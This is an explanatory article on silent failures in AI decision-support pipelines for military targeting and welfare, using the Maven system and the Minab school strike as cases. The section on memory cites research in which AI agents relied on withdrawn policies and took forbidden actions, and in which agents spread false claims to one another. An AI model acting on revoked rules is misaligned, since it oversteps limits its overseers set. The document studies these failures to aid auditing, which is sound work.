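# Silent failures in military and civilian AI recommendation systems: how errors spread and how audits can trace them

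## What a silent failure is and how a recommendation pipeline works

A silent failure is a wrong output that looks like any normal output and gives users no error message or warning. Such failures matter most when an official acts on a recommendation that other people and programs have assembled, as happens before many air strikes and debt notices.

In an invented example, a military database lists a warehouse outside a town as an enemy munitions depot. The enemy army left six years ago and a food wholesaler moved in, but nobody changed the entry. A model compares recent satellite images with the entry and finds lorries at the loading bays, which fit a depot as well as they fit a wholesaler. It ranks the site fourth on a list of several hundred. The reviewer sees coordinates, a sharp photograph, the label "munitions depot" and a score of 94 per cent, and approves the strike. Nothing has crashed,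 the photograph is genuine, and the score correctly measures how closely the images match the model's pattern for depots. But the score does not reflect when anyone last checked the entry.

### What counts as a silent failure

A recommendation pipeline is the chain of data sources, models, software and human steps that led to this approval. Its failure is silent if no warning reaches the user, even if the software recorded one in a server file that no reviewer opens. The table uses the warehouse example to distinguish silent failures from five similar cases.

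| Case | What happens at the warehouse | Why it is not a silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | The ranking software stops and the screen shows an error | The users know that they have no result |
| Flagged low-confidence output | The site appears with a notice that its entry is six years old | The warning reaches the reviewer |
| Dormant fault | The old entry sits in the database and no query has used it | No wrong output exists yet |
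| Deliberate misuse | A commander knows about the wholesaler and uses the recommendation as a pretext | The output does not mislead the person who acts |
| Correct recommendation, wrongly acted on | The system lists the site as civilian and a crew strikes it anyway | The output was right and the mistake came later |

Reliability engineers call an outdated database entry a fault, the false value it produces in a calculation an error, and the wrong result at the end a failure. A fault can lie dormant for years, so a long record without incidents is weak evidence that a database has no faults.

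Failures are harder to identify when the system gives a confidence score. If the screen shows "70 per cent" for a possible depot and the site turns out to be civilian, the system may still have worked as it should, since three in ten sites with that score should be something else. The score is misleading if far fewer than seven in ten of those sites are depots, or if users read it as the probability that the site is a lawful target when it measures only how closely images resemble each other.

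Misuse also differs from attack. An enemy who feeds false signals into a sensor acts deliberately, but the operators do not know it, so for them the result is a silent failure like any other. Because the display is part of the pipeline, a crew that strikes the wrong site because the display put two entries under one heading has not simply misapplied a correct recommendation.

### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

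The software in the example is a decision-support system, which analyses data and proposes or ranks options while a person formally decides. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, date such systems to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees, and note their use in medicine. Developers increasingly train them on data instead of writing the rules. A single system may combine image recognition with a language model that drafts briefings.

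The outputs of AI decision support systems range from description to advice. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes systems that flag relevant information, systems that forecast events such as troop movements, and systems that recommend actions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives an example from each end of this range in its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study it commissioned. One tool classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle, while another predicts with 85 per cent confidence that the vehicle is an enemy tank and advises a strike with long-range artillery. The second output depends on many more assumptions than the first, though it may take up no more space on the screen.

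An autonomous weapon, by contrast, identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. Some classifications include landmines, so an autonomous weapon need not contain AI. Blanchard and Bruun divide targeting into four phases: setting objectives, developing target lists and choosing the means of attack, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons are used only in the third phase, when the mission is carried out, whereas decision-support systems can be used in several. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a target, it can kill at once, while a decision-support system's mistake does harm only if people act on it.

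That intermediate step is the main reason to regard decision support as the safer technology. It is a good reason when the person can detect the mistake, but a weaker one when automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, turns the reviewer into what Blanchard and Bruun call a "passive approver". Errors in decision support can also affect decisions for longer, because one false entry on a target list can influence them for weeks before anyone fires.

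The Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform with which the US military combines intelligence data and develops targets, is a prominent example. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to search drone footage with computer vision (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). A five-year contract extended it to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). In late 2024 it gained Claude, Anthropic's language model, and commanders can now generate target lists by type and rank them by strategic importance. Maven helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days in 2026, and its users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September, according to officials quoted in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The Pentagon has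 since replaced Claude, because Anthropic insisted on contract limits on mass surveillance of US citizens and on fully autonomous lethal weapons, which the Pentagon rejected. Accounts of the date conflict. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in September that Maven had switched "months ago" and that its users were working with ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). BBC sources said the military was still actively using Claude around the end of that month, according to a Russian-language summary (hronika.info 2026, *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту*). By 11 October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, had said the replacement was complete and listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan 2026,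 *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Adoption kept growing. The Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), and Poland had signed a contract for it by 30 November (Adamowski 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

### The stages of a pipeline

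Military doctrines divide the process from sensor to strike differently, but eight stages cover most of it. Much of the detail below comes from a hypothetical targeting task in *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways.

1. Collection. Sensors and people gather raw material such as radar signals, drone images and intercepted calls. Each source leaves something out. The researcher Arthur Holland Michel, in Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong*, gives the case of an infrared satellite, whose feed contains no colour. That gap matters if colour would distinguish a civilian object from a military one.

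2. Database. Analysts store sites as entries with coordinates and a function and, in a well-kept system, the source and date of the last check. Later stages tend to take the stored function as given. The warehouse mistake sits here, and a preliminary US assessment traced the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, to outdated maps.

3. Model. A rule-based program always returns the same output for the same input. A machine-learning model works with probabilities: it labels an object a missile to the degree that it resembles the objects labelled "missile" in its training data. The ICRC observations warn that such models can fail in ways that testing did not anticipate and set off "cascading errors" through every later function.

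4. Fusion and ranking. Software joins the reports on each site and puts the sites in order. In the sketch by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, intercepted talk between commanders, images of concealed vehicles and social media posts by nearby civilians all bear on one candidate site. Agreement of this kind is strong evidence if the sources are independent. It is much weaker if an analyst interpreted the images with the old database label already in view.

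5. Display. The analyst receives a ranked list with confidence levels, sources and an estimate of harm to civilians nearby. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier data-analysis systems, in the words of the Pentagon's AI chief that Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports. A merged picture saves time. It may also remove the occasions on which an officer would have noticed two systems disagreeing.

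6. Human approval. A targeting analyst selects a site and asks for strike options, which the software builds by pairing available aircraft or launchers with munitions. A commander and a military lawyer then weigh them. When one output merges steps that people used to carry out separately, the ICRC observations caution, the last person may have nothing left to do but accept or reject a finished plan.

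7. Action. A unit fires at the coordinates, and nobody can withdraw the recommendation any more.

8. Feedback. Damage reports return to the system. Maven can turn them into new target lists within minutes, according to Klare. But a report that the warehouse has collapsed confirms only that the weapon hit the warehouse. It does not test the label, which can therefore survive the strike that it caused.

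The stages do not always run in order. In the imaginary task, new intelligence indicates that the target is about to move, and the analyst asks for new options using only the forces already on station. The revised plan uses a munition with a larger blast radius, and the software updates its estimate of civilian harm. This gives the officers a useful and real choice, but the second run can begin at the ranking or planning stage, so they may deliberate carefully about the blast radius without anyone rechecking the database entry.

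A welfare decision can pass through the same stages. Suppose an agency pays single parents a higher rate. It collects claim forms and copies addresses from a population register. The register still lists one claimant's former partner at her home because he moved abroad without notifying anyone. One program looks for claims where two adults share an address and calculates what the claimant would have received as half of a couple. Another adds employment records and ranks the cases by the money at stake. The caseworker sees the words "undeclared partner", a monthly table and a total, and approves a debt notice. The agency then deducts the debt from later payments.

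Feedback can reinforce the mistake here too. The claimant may find it difficult to prove that somebody does not live with her, and may pay without appealing. If the agency counts every unchallenged debt as confirmed, the system will appear accurate in its statistics, and a model trained on those cases will flag more like them. A large difference from targeting is that the claimant receives a notice and can object before the loss becomes permanent, at least where the notice states which record the agency relied on. People in a building on a target list normally get no such chance, so the checks before approval matter more.

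### Whether the machine or the user fails

Holland Michel objects to saying that AI systems fail, as the term "silent failure" does. He writes in Just Security that "AI systems do not fail" unless someone has hacked them or they suffer a strictly technical malfunction. Otherwise they produce what their algorithms and code determine. If a system labels a child with a stick as an adult with a gun and soldiers kill the child, then in his view the software did what its designers built it to do, and the humans were at fault. His reason is partly legal, since militaries accept that machines bear no responsibility under the laws of war. He argues that if a machine's correct output doesn't count as complying with the law, its wrong output can't count as a breach.

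The legal point is sound, and the ICRC observations also hold that people must make the legal judgement about an attack and cannot transfer responsibility for it to a program. Reviewers also need to know the assumptions behind a system's recommendations so that they can allow for them. Holland Michel imagines a rule that marks any object approaching at more than 300 knots as a potential threat. The rule may work well over an empty sea, but commercial airliners often fly faster than that, sometimes towards military bases. Similarly, reporting on Gaza described frequent changes of phone number as one indicator of a combatant, although civilians there often change numbers because they have lost their phones or service in the war.

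"Fail" can mean either to be at fault or to not do what is needed, so software can fail even when only its users are at fault. A bridge that collapses has failed in the second sense. So has an air-defence display that marks an airliner as a threat, even though it applied its rule correctly, because its operators need it to tell threats from other traffic. Calling this a failure does not assign legal blame to the software or excuse anyone who relied on it.

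The user-centred account can also leave no one accountable. Holland Michel concedes that an operator cannot be fully to blame for assumptions and biases that nobody disclosed. He doubts that the designers or the leaders who adopted the system would answer for them either, and calls the result an accountability gap. In the warehouse case, blaming the reviewer would overlook the people who left the entry unchecked and those who designed a screen without dates.

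In Palantir's defence of Maven, Sankar rejects the idea that AI picks targets and describes targeting as a process. He said in the interview that Stan reports that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. Assuming forty-hour weeks, staff time per strike fell from about four hours to about 14 seconds. If targeting is a process, an investigator has to examine the whole process, including how its design leaves a reviewer about 14 seconds per strike.

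Silent failure is therefore most usefully defined for the whole pipeline and judged against the pipeline's purpose. A recommendation pipeline fails silently when it delivers, in normal form and without warning, a recommendation that is wrong for that purpose. In targeting, the purpose includes telling military objectives from civilian ones. In welfare, it is to establish what the law entitles a person to, even if an agency's managers would prefer to recover as much money as possible. By this definition, a pipeline can fail even when every program in it meets its specification. It can also work despite an error in one part, as when a model mislabels the warehouse and a reviewer who knows the town removes it from the list.

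The definition does not settle who, if anyone, is to blame. If the wholesaler had moved in the night before, the recommendation would have been just as wrong, but perhaps nobody would have been careless. To judge whether anyone was careless, an investigator has to know what information each person and program had at the time.

Logs can help trace silent failures. They are time-stamped records of what a system received, produced and showed, and of what its users did. In an independent audit, people who do not answer to the operator or supplier examine such evidence and have access to the underlying records.

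## How an upstream error spreads through a pipeline

The outdated warehouse entry is an upstream error, meaning a mistake in data, a label or a model output that later steps take as input. Error propagation means that such a mistake passes through later steps, which may leave it unchanged, enlarge it, hide it or catch it. The ranking software enlarged the error by listing a neglected database entry as the fourth most urgent site. The display then hid the error by leaving out the date.

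Engineers described the problem before language models came into wide use. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google warned of "undeclared consumers", programs that read a model's output without the knowledge of the team that maintains it. When the team changes the model, those programs behave differently too. For *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021), Sambasivan and colleagues, also at Google, interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, Africa and the United States. They called the harmful effects that build up downstream of neglected data problems "data cascades", and 92 per cent of the practitioners had experienced at least one. That figure is a share of practitioners, so it does not measure how many projects are affected.

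### How errors enter

Stale data are records that were once correct but no longer match the world. They accumulate even if nobody enters a wrong value. If 3 per cent of the sites in a database of 10,000 change their use each year and nobody rechecks them, nearly 1,700 entries (about 17 per cent) are wrong after six years. Tracing an entry to its source does not reveal the problem. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) points out that, in the stored memories of AI systems, the link between a record and its source stays correct after a newer record has replaced that source. An auditor who looked up the warehouse would find a genuine report that was accurate on its date. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, argue that in the Minab school strike AI sped up the use of outdated intelligence without necessarily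 creating it.

A wrong label, by contrast, is false from the start. For example, an annotator might mark every fire station in an image collection as a vehicle depot, and a team might then use the collection to train and test a model. If fire stations make up 5 per cent of the images, a model that has learned to repeat the error can score 100 per cent on the test, while one that identifies every building correctly scores 95. Real answer keys can contain mistakes on this scale. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) describes an audit of a test in rough numerical estimation that flagged 5.5 per cent of the items as possible label errors.

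Some errors come from accurately measuring the wrong thing. Planners may want to know how important each site is to the enemy, while their software uses the number of intelligence reports about the site as a proxy for importance. A depot that a drone passes every day might produce 30 reports a month, while a more important one in a cloudy valley might produce two. Checking the counts against the original reports won't reveal this error, because the counts are correct.

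A model may also be used on data unlike its training data. Suppose a model learned to recognise depots near a front line, where half of all large sheds were depots, and that it flags 90 per cent of depots and 10 per cent of other sheds. Among 100 sheds near the front, it flags 45 depots and 5 other sheds, so 90 per cent of its flags are right. An army then uses the model in an industrial town with 1,000 sheds, of which 20 are depots. The model flags 18 depots and 98 other sheds, so only about 16 per cent of its flags are right. Its error rates for depots and other sheds are the same as before, but a much smaller share of the sheds are depots. Unfamiliar roofs, weather or vehicles could also raise those error rates.

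Uncertainty is lost when software turns a score into a yes-or-no entry. Suppose a strike depends on three findings: the building is a depot, it is in use, and no civilians are there at night. The software gives these findings probabilities of 71, 72 and 73 per cent and marks anything above 70 per cent as confirmed, so the next screen shows three confirmed findings. If the probabilities are accurate and the findings are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.71 × 0.72 × 0.73, or about 37 per cent.

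The same loss occurs between AI agents, which are language models that work through tasks in steps and use other software. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, give the example of an agent choosing among three search queries. The agent sends the same query whether it favours it with 95 per cent probability or with 36 per cent against 34 and 30 for the others, and the query does not show the next component which case applies. When Shi and colleagues attached a signal of uncertainty to the output, the downstream models became less overconfident. Their paper mainly argues a position and its tests are small, but the results support passing scores along. A score may still mislead if it is passed on alone. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) warns that an uncertainty value can survive while the system loses track of what the value refers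 to. For example, the 94 per cent on the warehouse reviewer's screen measured the similarity of images but appeared beside a target label.

### Copies, corrections and feedback loops

One mistake can become many when software copies it. *The Amplifier Effect* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) examines two EU-funded platforms that small firms use to assess their own compliance with cybersecurity rules. The platforms store links between similar questions in different sets of rules, and an AI service suggests more links. When a user answers one question, the software copies the answer and its evidence file to every linked question.

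In a worked example by Kekatos and colleagues, a firm answers "Yes" when asked whether its risk assessment covers known vulnerabilities, and attaches as proof a scan that covered only one of the product's three components. The platform copies the answer to three more questions, so four compliance claims rest on an incomplete scan. Kekatos and colleagues estimate the number of claims per answer as 1 + k(F − 1), where F is the number of sets of rules and k is the average number of links from a question to each of the other sets. If F is 4 and k is 3, one answer supports ten claims. They call this an upper bound, since the real number depends on how many links a firm's questions have.

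Copying alone leaves the share of false claims unchanged. If 2 of 100 answers are wrong and every answer becomes ten claims, 20 of 1,000 claims are wrong, which is still 2 per cent. But the false claims now come in groups that agree with one another. If a person had answered each question separately, one of the ten answers might have contradicted the rest and prompted a second look. The log can also make one human decision look like several, because the platform makes a separate entry for each copied answer.

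Kekatos and colleagues read the code of the two platforms, which come from projects they work on, and rated eleven commercial tools mainly from public product pages. They did not analyse any users' answers, so their study shows that one mistake can spread in this way, but not how often it does. They recommend that a user confirm each copy that would overwrite an earlier answer or fill in a mandatory question from an optional one.

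Errors also persist in copies after the original record is corrected. If an analyst corrects the warehouse entry on Monday, the target list that planners exported on Friday may still carry the old label, as may a briefing slide and a file that an ally downloaded. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a simulated supply-chain assistant. In each run the assistant received 24 facts, six of them false, and stored the conclusions it drew from them. The researchers replaced each false fact 20 steps after it arrived and then asked further questions. With an outdated conclusion still in memory, the assistant answered 90.7 per cent of 462 questions correctly. When the researchers removed the conclusion, accuracy rose to 99.6 per cent. When they instead replaced it with an unrelated statement of the same length, accuracy was 99.1 per cent,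 so the drop came from the outdated content and not from the extra text.

Marking a record as withdrawn may not stop an AI agent from acting on it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five memory systems for AI agents with pairs of contradictory policies. In one pair, an old rule let a single reviewer approve a software release and a new rule forbade this. Two of the systems returned both rules, though one did so only with a setting that is off by default. Both systems ranked the withdrawn rule above the current one in every scenario, and the agents then took the forbidden action in more than 40% of trials. A second query to the same store would not be an independent check, because it could return the same withdrawn rule. Checking the rule's origin would not help either, because the organisation had issued it.

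Even a model that recognises an outdated memory may not apply the update, according to *STALE* (2026), a test built on 400 scenarios. Developers have also worked less on undoing a record's effects than on editing the record. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) covers 127 works that deal with updates and 27 that deal with rolling a system back. *MemTX* (2026), a design for repairing an agent's memory, can correct only those copies whose origin the system recorded. If the agent has already paid a refund because of a false record, the software can only log the payment as an irreversible effect, and a military strike is also irreversible.

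Repairing a component can cause errors downstream if another component has learned to compensate for the fault. For example, if a rangefinder reads 100 metres too far, a targeting program might learn to subtract 100 metres. If technicians then repair the rangefinder without telling the program's maintainers, every distance comes out 100 metres short. Sculley and colleagues called such layers of adjustment "correction cascades" and warned that they can make improvements to the underlying component harmful.

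In a feedback loop, a pipeline's outputs return as new inputs. A language model might draft a weekly summary that repeats the warehouse label, while another program attaches each summary to the database entry as a supporting report. After ten weeks the entry has ten supporting reports, all derived from the entry itself. False entries can also multiply, for instance if software treats the buildings around a supposed depot as part of the same site. Their number grows if the loop creates them faster than reviewers remove them. Suppose there are 20 false entries, each false entry produces an average of 0.3 new ones a month, and reviewers remove 10 per cent of the existing ones each month. The number grows by a fifth each month and reaches about 180 after a year. If reviewers remove 40 per cent, it falls by a tenth each month, to about 6 after a year.

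### How many errors get past the checks

The usual defence against all these errors is to add checks. Let eᵢ be the small probability that stage i introduces an error, and dⱼ the probability that a later stage j catches it. The share of recommendations that leave the pipeline with an undetected error is then

undetected rate ≈ Σᵢ eᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − dⱼ), where j runs over all stages after i.

The formula multiplies each stage's error rate by the chance that every later check misses the error, then adds the results. It is approximate because it counts a recommendation with two errors twice, but this hardly matters when errors are rare.

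In a hypothetical set of 1,000 recommendations, 20 (2 per cent) rest on a false database entry. Three checks follow, and each catches 80 per cent of the false entries that reach it. On average, the first leaves 4, the second 0.8 and the third 0.16. At that rate, an organisation would process more than 6,000 recommendations for each false entry that passed all three checks.

Errors that enter the pipeline late pass through fewer checks. Suppose that the model adds errors to 1 per cent of recommendations after the first check, and the display adds errors to 0.5 per cent after the second. Per 1,000 recommendations, 0.16 errors from the database, 0.4 from the model and 1 from the display go undetected. The display has the lowest error rate but contributes most of the undetected errors. From these figures, a manager might conclude that old database entries matter least.

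That conclusion holds only if the checks are independent. Suppose instead that the image analyst, the ranking software and the lawyer all rely on the same database label, so none of them can detect nine in ten of the false entries. Then 18 of the 20 pass all three checks. The checks work as before on the other two, missing 0.016 entries on average, so about 18 false entries survive instead of 0.16. The table gives the results for other proportions and for a fourth check.

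| Checks, each catching 80 per cent of the errors visible to it | False entries that survive, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Three checks, every error visible | 0.16 |
| Three checks, 1 error in 20 invisible to all | 1.2 |
| Three checks, half of the errors invisible to all | 10.1 |
| Three checks, 9 errors in 10 invisible to all | 18.0 |
| The same, plus a fourth check that uses the same label | 18.0 |
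| The same, plus a fourth check that uses a separate source | 3.6 |

If three checks all miss the same 5% of errors, seven times as many errors go undetected as when the checks fail independently. A fourth check of the same kind catches almost none of the remaining errors, but one that uses separate evidence, such as a recent report from someone who has seen the building, catches four-fifths of them.

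The formula still holds in the bad case if dⱼ means the chance that a check catches an error which all earlier checks have missed. With nine in ten errors invisible, that chance is 8 per cent at the first check, under 2 per cent at the second and about 0.4 per cent at the third. Examiners could easily miss these low rates if they plant errors by altering the label while the images and reports still show the truth. These errors are visible, so each check may catch 80 per cent of them. The 80 per cent figure is an assumption, and human reviewers may do much worse.

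*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives a similar limit for groups of AI agents. If n agents work on separate subtasks and one uncaught error spoils the result, the group fails at most n times as often as a single agent. The derivation also assumes that the agents' errors are independent and that a central checker, if there is one, catches a constant share of them.

### Errors that several checks share

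A shared-source error is one that several checks miss because they all rely on the same faulty source. This dependence also makes their agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose that, before any report arrives, the warehouse is as likely to be a depot as not, and that each source identifies such buildings correctly 80 per cent of the time. A report of a depot is then four times as likely if the building is a depot as if it is not, so one report raises the probability from 50 to 80 per cent. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4, to 64 to 1, or a probability of 98 per cent.

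Now suppose that the second and third sources repeat the first. They would report a depot whether or not the building was one, so their agreement adds no information and the probability remains 80 per cent. If each copies the first nine times in ten and otherwise assesses the building independently, the probability rises only to about 82 per cent. The screen would show "3 sources agree" in all these cases.

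*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures how far language models' errors are from being independent. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, for example on whether one follows from the other. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it. The number of effectively independent votes is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.391, the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. Some of these errors may be real disputes about meaning, since a third of the pairs came from those on which the human annotators disagreed most.

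Models also fail together on questions with clear answers. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 per cent, more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could be anywhere between 3 and 8 per cent. No method of choosing among the models' answers can help when every answer is wrong, and an organisation that compares its checks only two at a time will underestimate how often they all fail together.

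A majority vote among models can be wrong even when one of them is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models correctly answered 98.4 per cent of the questions about Colombian law. Their majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, on average, and so outvoted those that were right.

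Models bought from different suppliers can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a Google model and one from the company Writer that gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions on which both failed, although neither company had announced a connection. More accurate models also tended to share more errors. Human judgement may add more variety. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

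These studies deal with text, where the common cause is probably similar training data or hard questions. In the warehouse case, the common cause is a single database entry. The same arithmetic applies to both, but a stale entry may be more dangerous because when every stage reads from the same source, they can all make the same error.

### Experiments with multi-step AI systems

Researchers can study how an error spreads by planting one in a system of communicating agents. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They ran each question with and without planted errors, using three Qwen models and six arrangements of agents, including a simple sequence, a vote and a debate. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error was in the input that all agents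 shared, but by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it.

When agents share an input, an error in it reaches more of them and leaves none with a clean copy. The experiment does not separate these two effects, which would usually occur together in a real pipeline. The largest model was the most accurate without planted errors, but its accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 points when the shared input was wrong. The size of the drop also depended on how the agents were arranged. With one of the models, accuracy fell from 38 to 8 per cent in a network of interconnected agents, but only from 34 to 28 per cent in an arrangement with rounds of feedback.

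Yu and colleagues also disabled one agent at a time and tried to identify it from the effects. Choosing the agent whose work had changed most was correct in 43 per cent of cases. Subtracting the changes each agent had inherited from earlier ones raised this to 77 per cent. An investigator who blames the stage with the most visible damage will therefore often be wrong.

A group of agents can come to agree on a false claim by repeating it to one another. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one false claim in groups of agents and counted how many came to state or rely on it. Their model, which closely matched the observed spread, predicts a final share of 82 to 100 per cent, depending on how the agents were connected. The number of agents using the claim grows if the probability that one agent passes it to another, multiplied by a measure of how densely the agents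 are connected, exceeds the rate at which agents drop it. This is the same condition as in the feedback loop above. In the best-fitting versions of the model, agents dropped the claim at a rate of at most 2.5 per cent per round.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the broadest comparison so far, gives less clear evidence of harm. The researchers tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and arrangements, giving single agents and groups the same computing budget. They calculated how much errors multiplied in the record of each system's work, with a single agent set at 1. The factor was 17.2 for agents that worked separately and pooled their results unchecked, 7.8 for agents that debated, and 4.4 for agents under a coordinator that checked their work.

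These factors support central checking as a way to reduce errors in the intermediate work, but they do not show that a system's final answers are 17 times as likely to be wrong. Groups with a coordinator multiplied errors fourfold, yet completed almost as many tasks as single agents (46.3 per cent against 46.6 per cent). Agents working separately did worse, at 37 per cent, although error multiplication had no significant overall effect on success once Kim and colleagues allowed for other features, such as coordination overhead. The factor of 17.2 also exceeds the limit in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* for groups of up to four agents, so the two works cannot be measuring the same thing.

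### When later stages correct errors

Later stages of a pipeline catch many of the mistakes made in earlier ones, which is partly why organisations build pipelines with many stages. In the worked example, fewer than one in a hundred false entries survived when the checks were independent. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the groups largely coped with an error that reached only one agent. Kim and colleagues found that groups whose members checked one another made, on average, 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors than single agents.

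A later stage is most likely to correct an error when it has evidence that the earlier stage lacked. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, a coordinator could compare several agents' work, and errors in which an agent left out something already established fell by about two-thirds. Factual errors rose by 4.6 per cent when agents worked separately and nobody compared their results. In the warehouse case, a reviewer has such evidence if they know the town, but not if they see only the database label.

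A later stage is also more likely to catch an error that breaks a rule it can test. In financial analysis, where the outputs were structured figures, checking reduced factual errors by 31.4 per cent, the best result in that study. Software can reject coordinates in the sea or a payment above the legal maximum, but it has no comparable rule for a false label that is plausible, has the right format and matches the picture.

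Some errors do no harm because the conclusion has other support. If a site counts as military when it houses either troops or weapons, and it houses both, a mistake about the troops does not change its classification. In the simulations by Chae and colleagues, only about a quarter of the conclusions derived from a corrected fact needed repair. A record of which facts actually supported each conclusion covered about half of the full chain of descent in the longest chains, but following it found between 95 and 100 per cent of the wrong conclusions. Following a random selection of links of the same size found only about two-thirds. Operators may therefore not need to recheck every conclusion derived from an error if they recorded what each one depended on.

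More capable models will not necessarily correct more errors. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of large models reach near-total consensus and correct few errors, while small models stay more independent. Kim and colleagues found that more capable models performed better both alone and in groups. Both findings can be true because a stronger model may make fewer mistakes of its own but still accept a persuasive mistake from another model.

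Stricter checks can also reject more true entries, which the compounding formula leaves out. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes between a later agent passing on an error, correcting it, and replacing a right answer with a wrong one. If each of the three checks in the worked example also rejects 5 per cent of the true entries that reach it, the pipeline loses about 140 of the 980 true entries to stop at most 20 false ones. An agency under pressure to deliver results may then relax the checks, which would lower the catch rate below the 80 per cent that its safety estimate assumes.

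## Stale data in a target database: the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike collapsed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in south-eastern Iran. The building had once belonged to the adjoining naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and US target data still labelled it as military. The case closely resembles the invented warehouse, except that an analyst had noticed and recorded the change years earlier.

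### The strike and its victims

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, and school staff asked parents by phone to collect their children early, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Many pupils were still waiting when several munitions hit at least five buildings in and around the compound.

Counts of the dead differ by source and date. Iranian state media reported about 150 deaths the day after the strike and later settled on 168. In March, Iranian officials said at least 175 people had died, most of them children, according to The New York Times (2026). Airwars, a London-based group that tracks conflicts, identified 157 victims by name after months of comparing open sources: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, of whom 26 worked at the school. The Associated Press reports that Airwars puts the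 total between 157 and 168. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), published in Newsweek, gives 156 deaths, including 120 children. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, gives "nearly 200", which is higher than any other figure here. The Airwars range has the best support, because the group has named everyone in its lower figure. No complete public list of the dead exists, and the blast left many bodies unrecognisable.

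The evidence that the United States fired the missile is strong. No other country in the war uses Tomahawk cruise missiles, and The New York Times verified a video of one hitting the base beside the school that day. People briefed on the military's preliminary findings told the newspaper that the strike was a US targeting mistake. President Trump has said he does not think the United States did it. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which is in charge of the campaign, testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to a summary of Bloomberg's reporting in The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*.

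According to these accounts, officers at Central Command prepared coordinates from the data they received, and the missile appears to have hit the building they chose. More accurate weapons would therefore not have saved the school.

### From naval building to school

The building's military label was once correct. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that a barrier went up between the building and the base between 2013 and 2016. Nearby watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter summary, reports that Bloomberg dates the completed walls and entrances to 2017 at the latest and describes a 2018 image with a football pitch and playground markings. By either account, the label had been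 out of date for at least about nine years when the missile struck.

The record was probably only partly out of date. The Guard's navy still used buildings on the same block, so an entry describing the whole site as a naval facility would have been right about most of it. Such an entry is harder to correct than one for a site that has changed completely, because an analyst who sees naval buildings in the compound can correctly confirm that the navy uses it and still miss the school. A separate entry for each building, with its own date of last inspection, would have required someone to check the school itself. People briefed on the inquiry told the Times that the "target coding" that reached Central Command did apply to the school building, but nobody has said publicly when an analyst assigned it or on what evidence.

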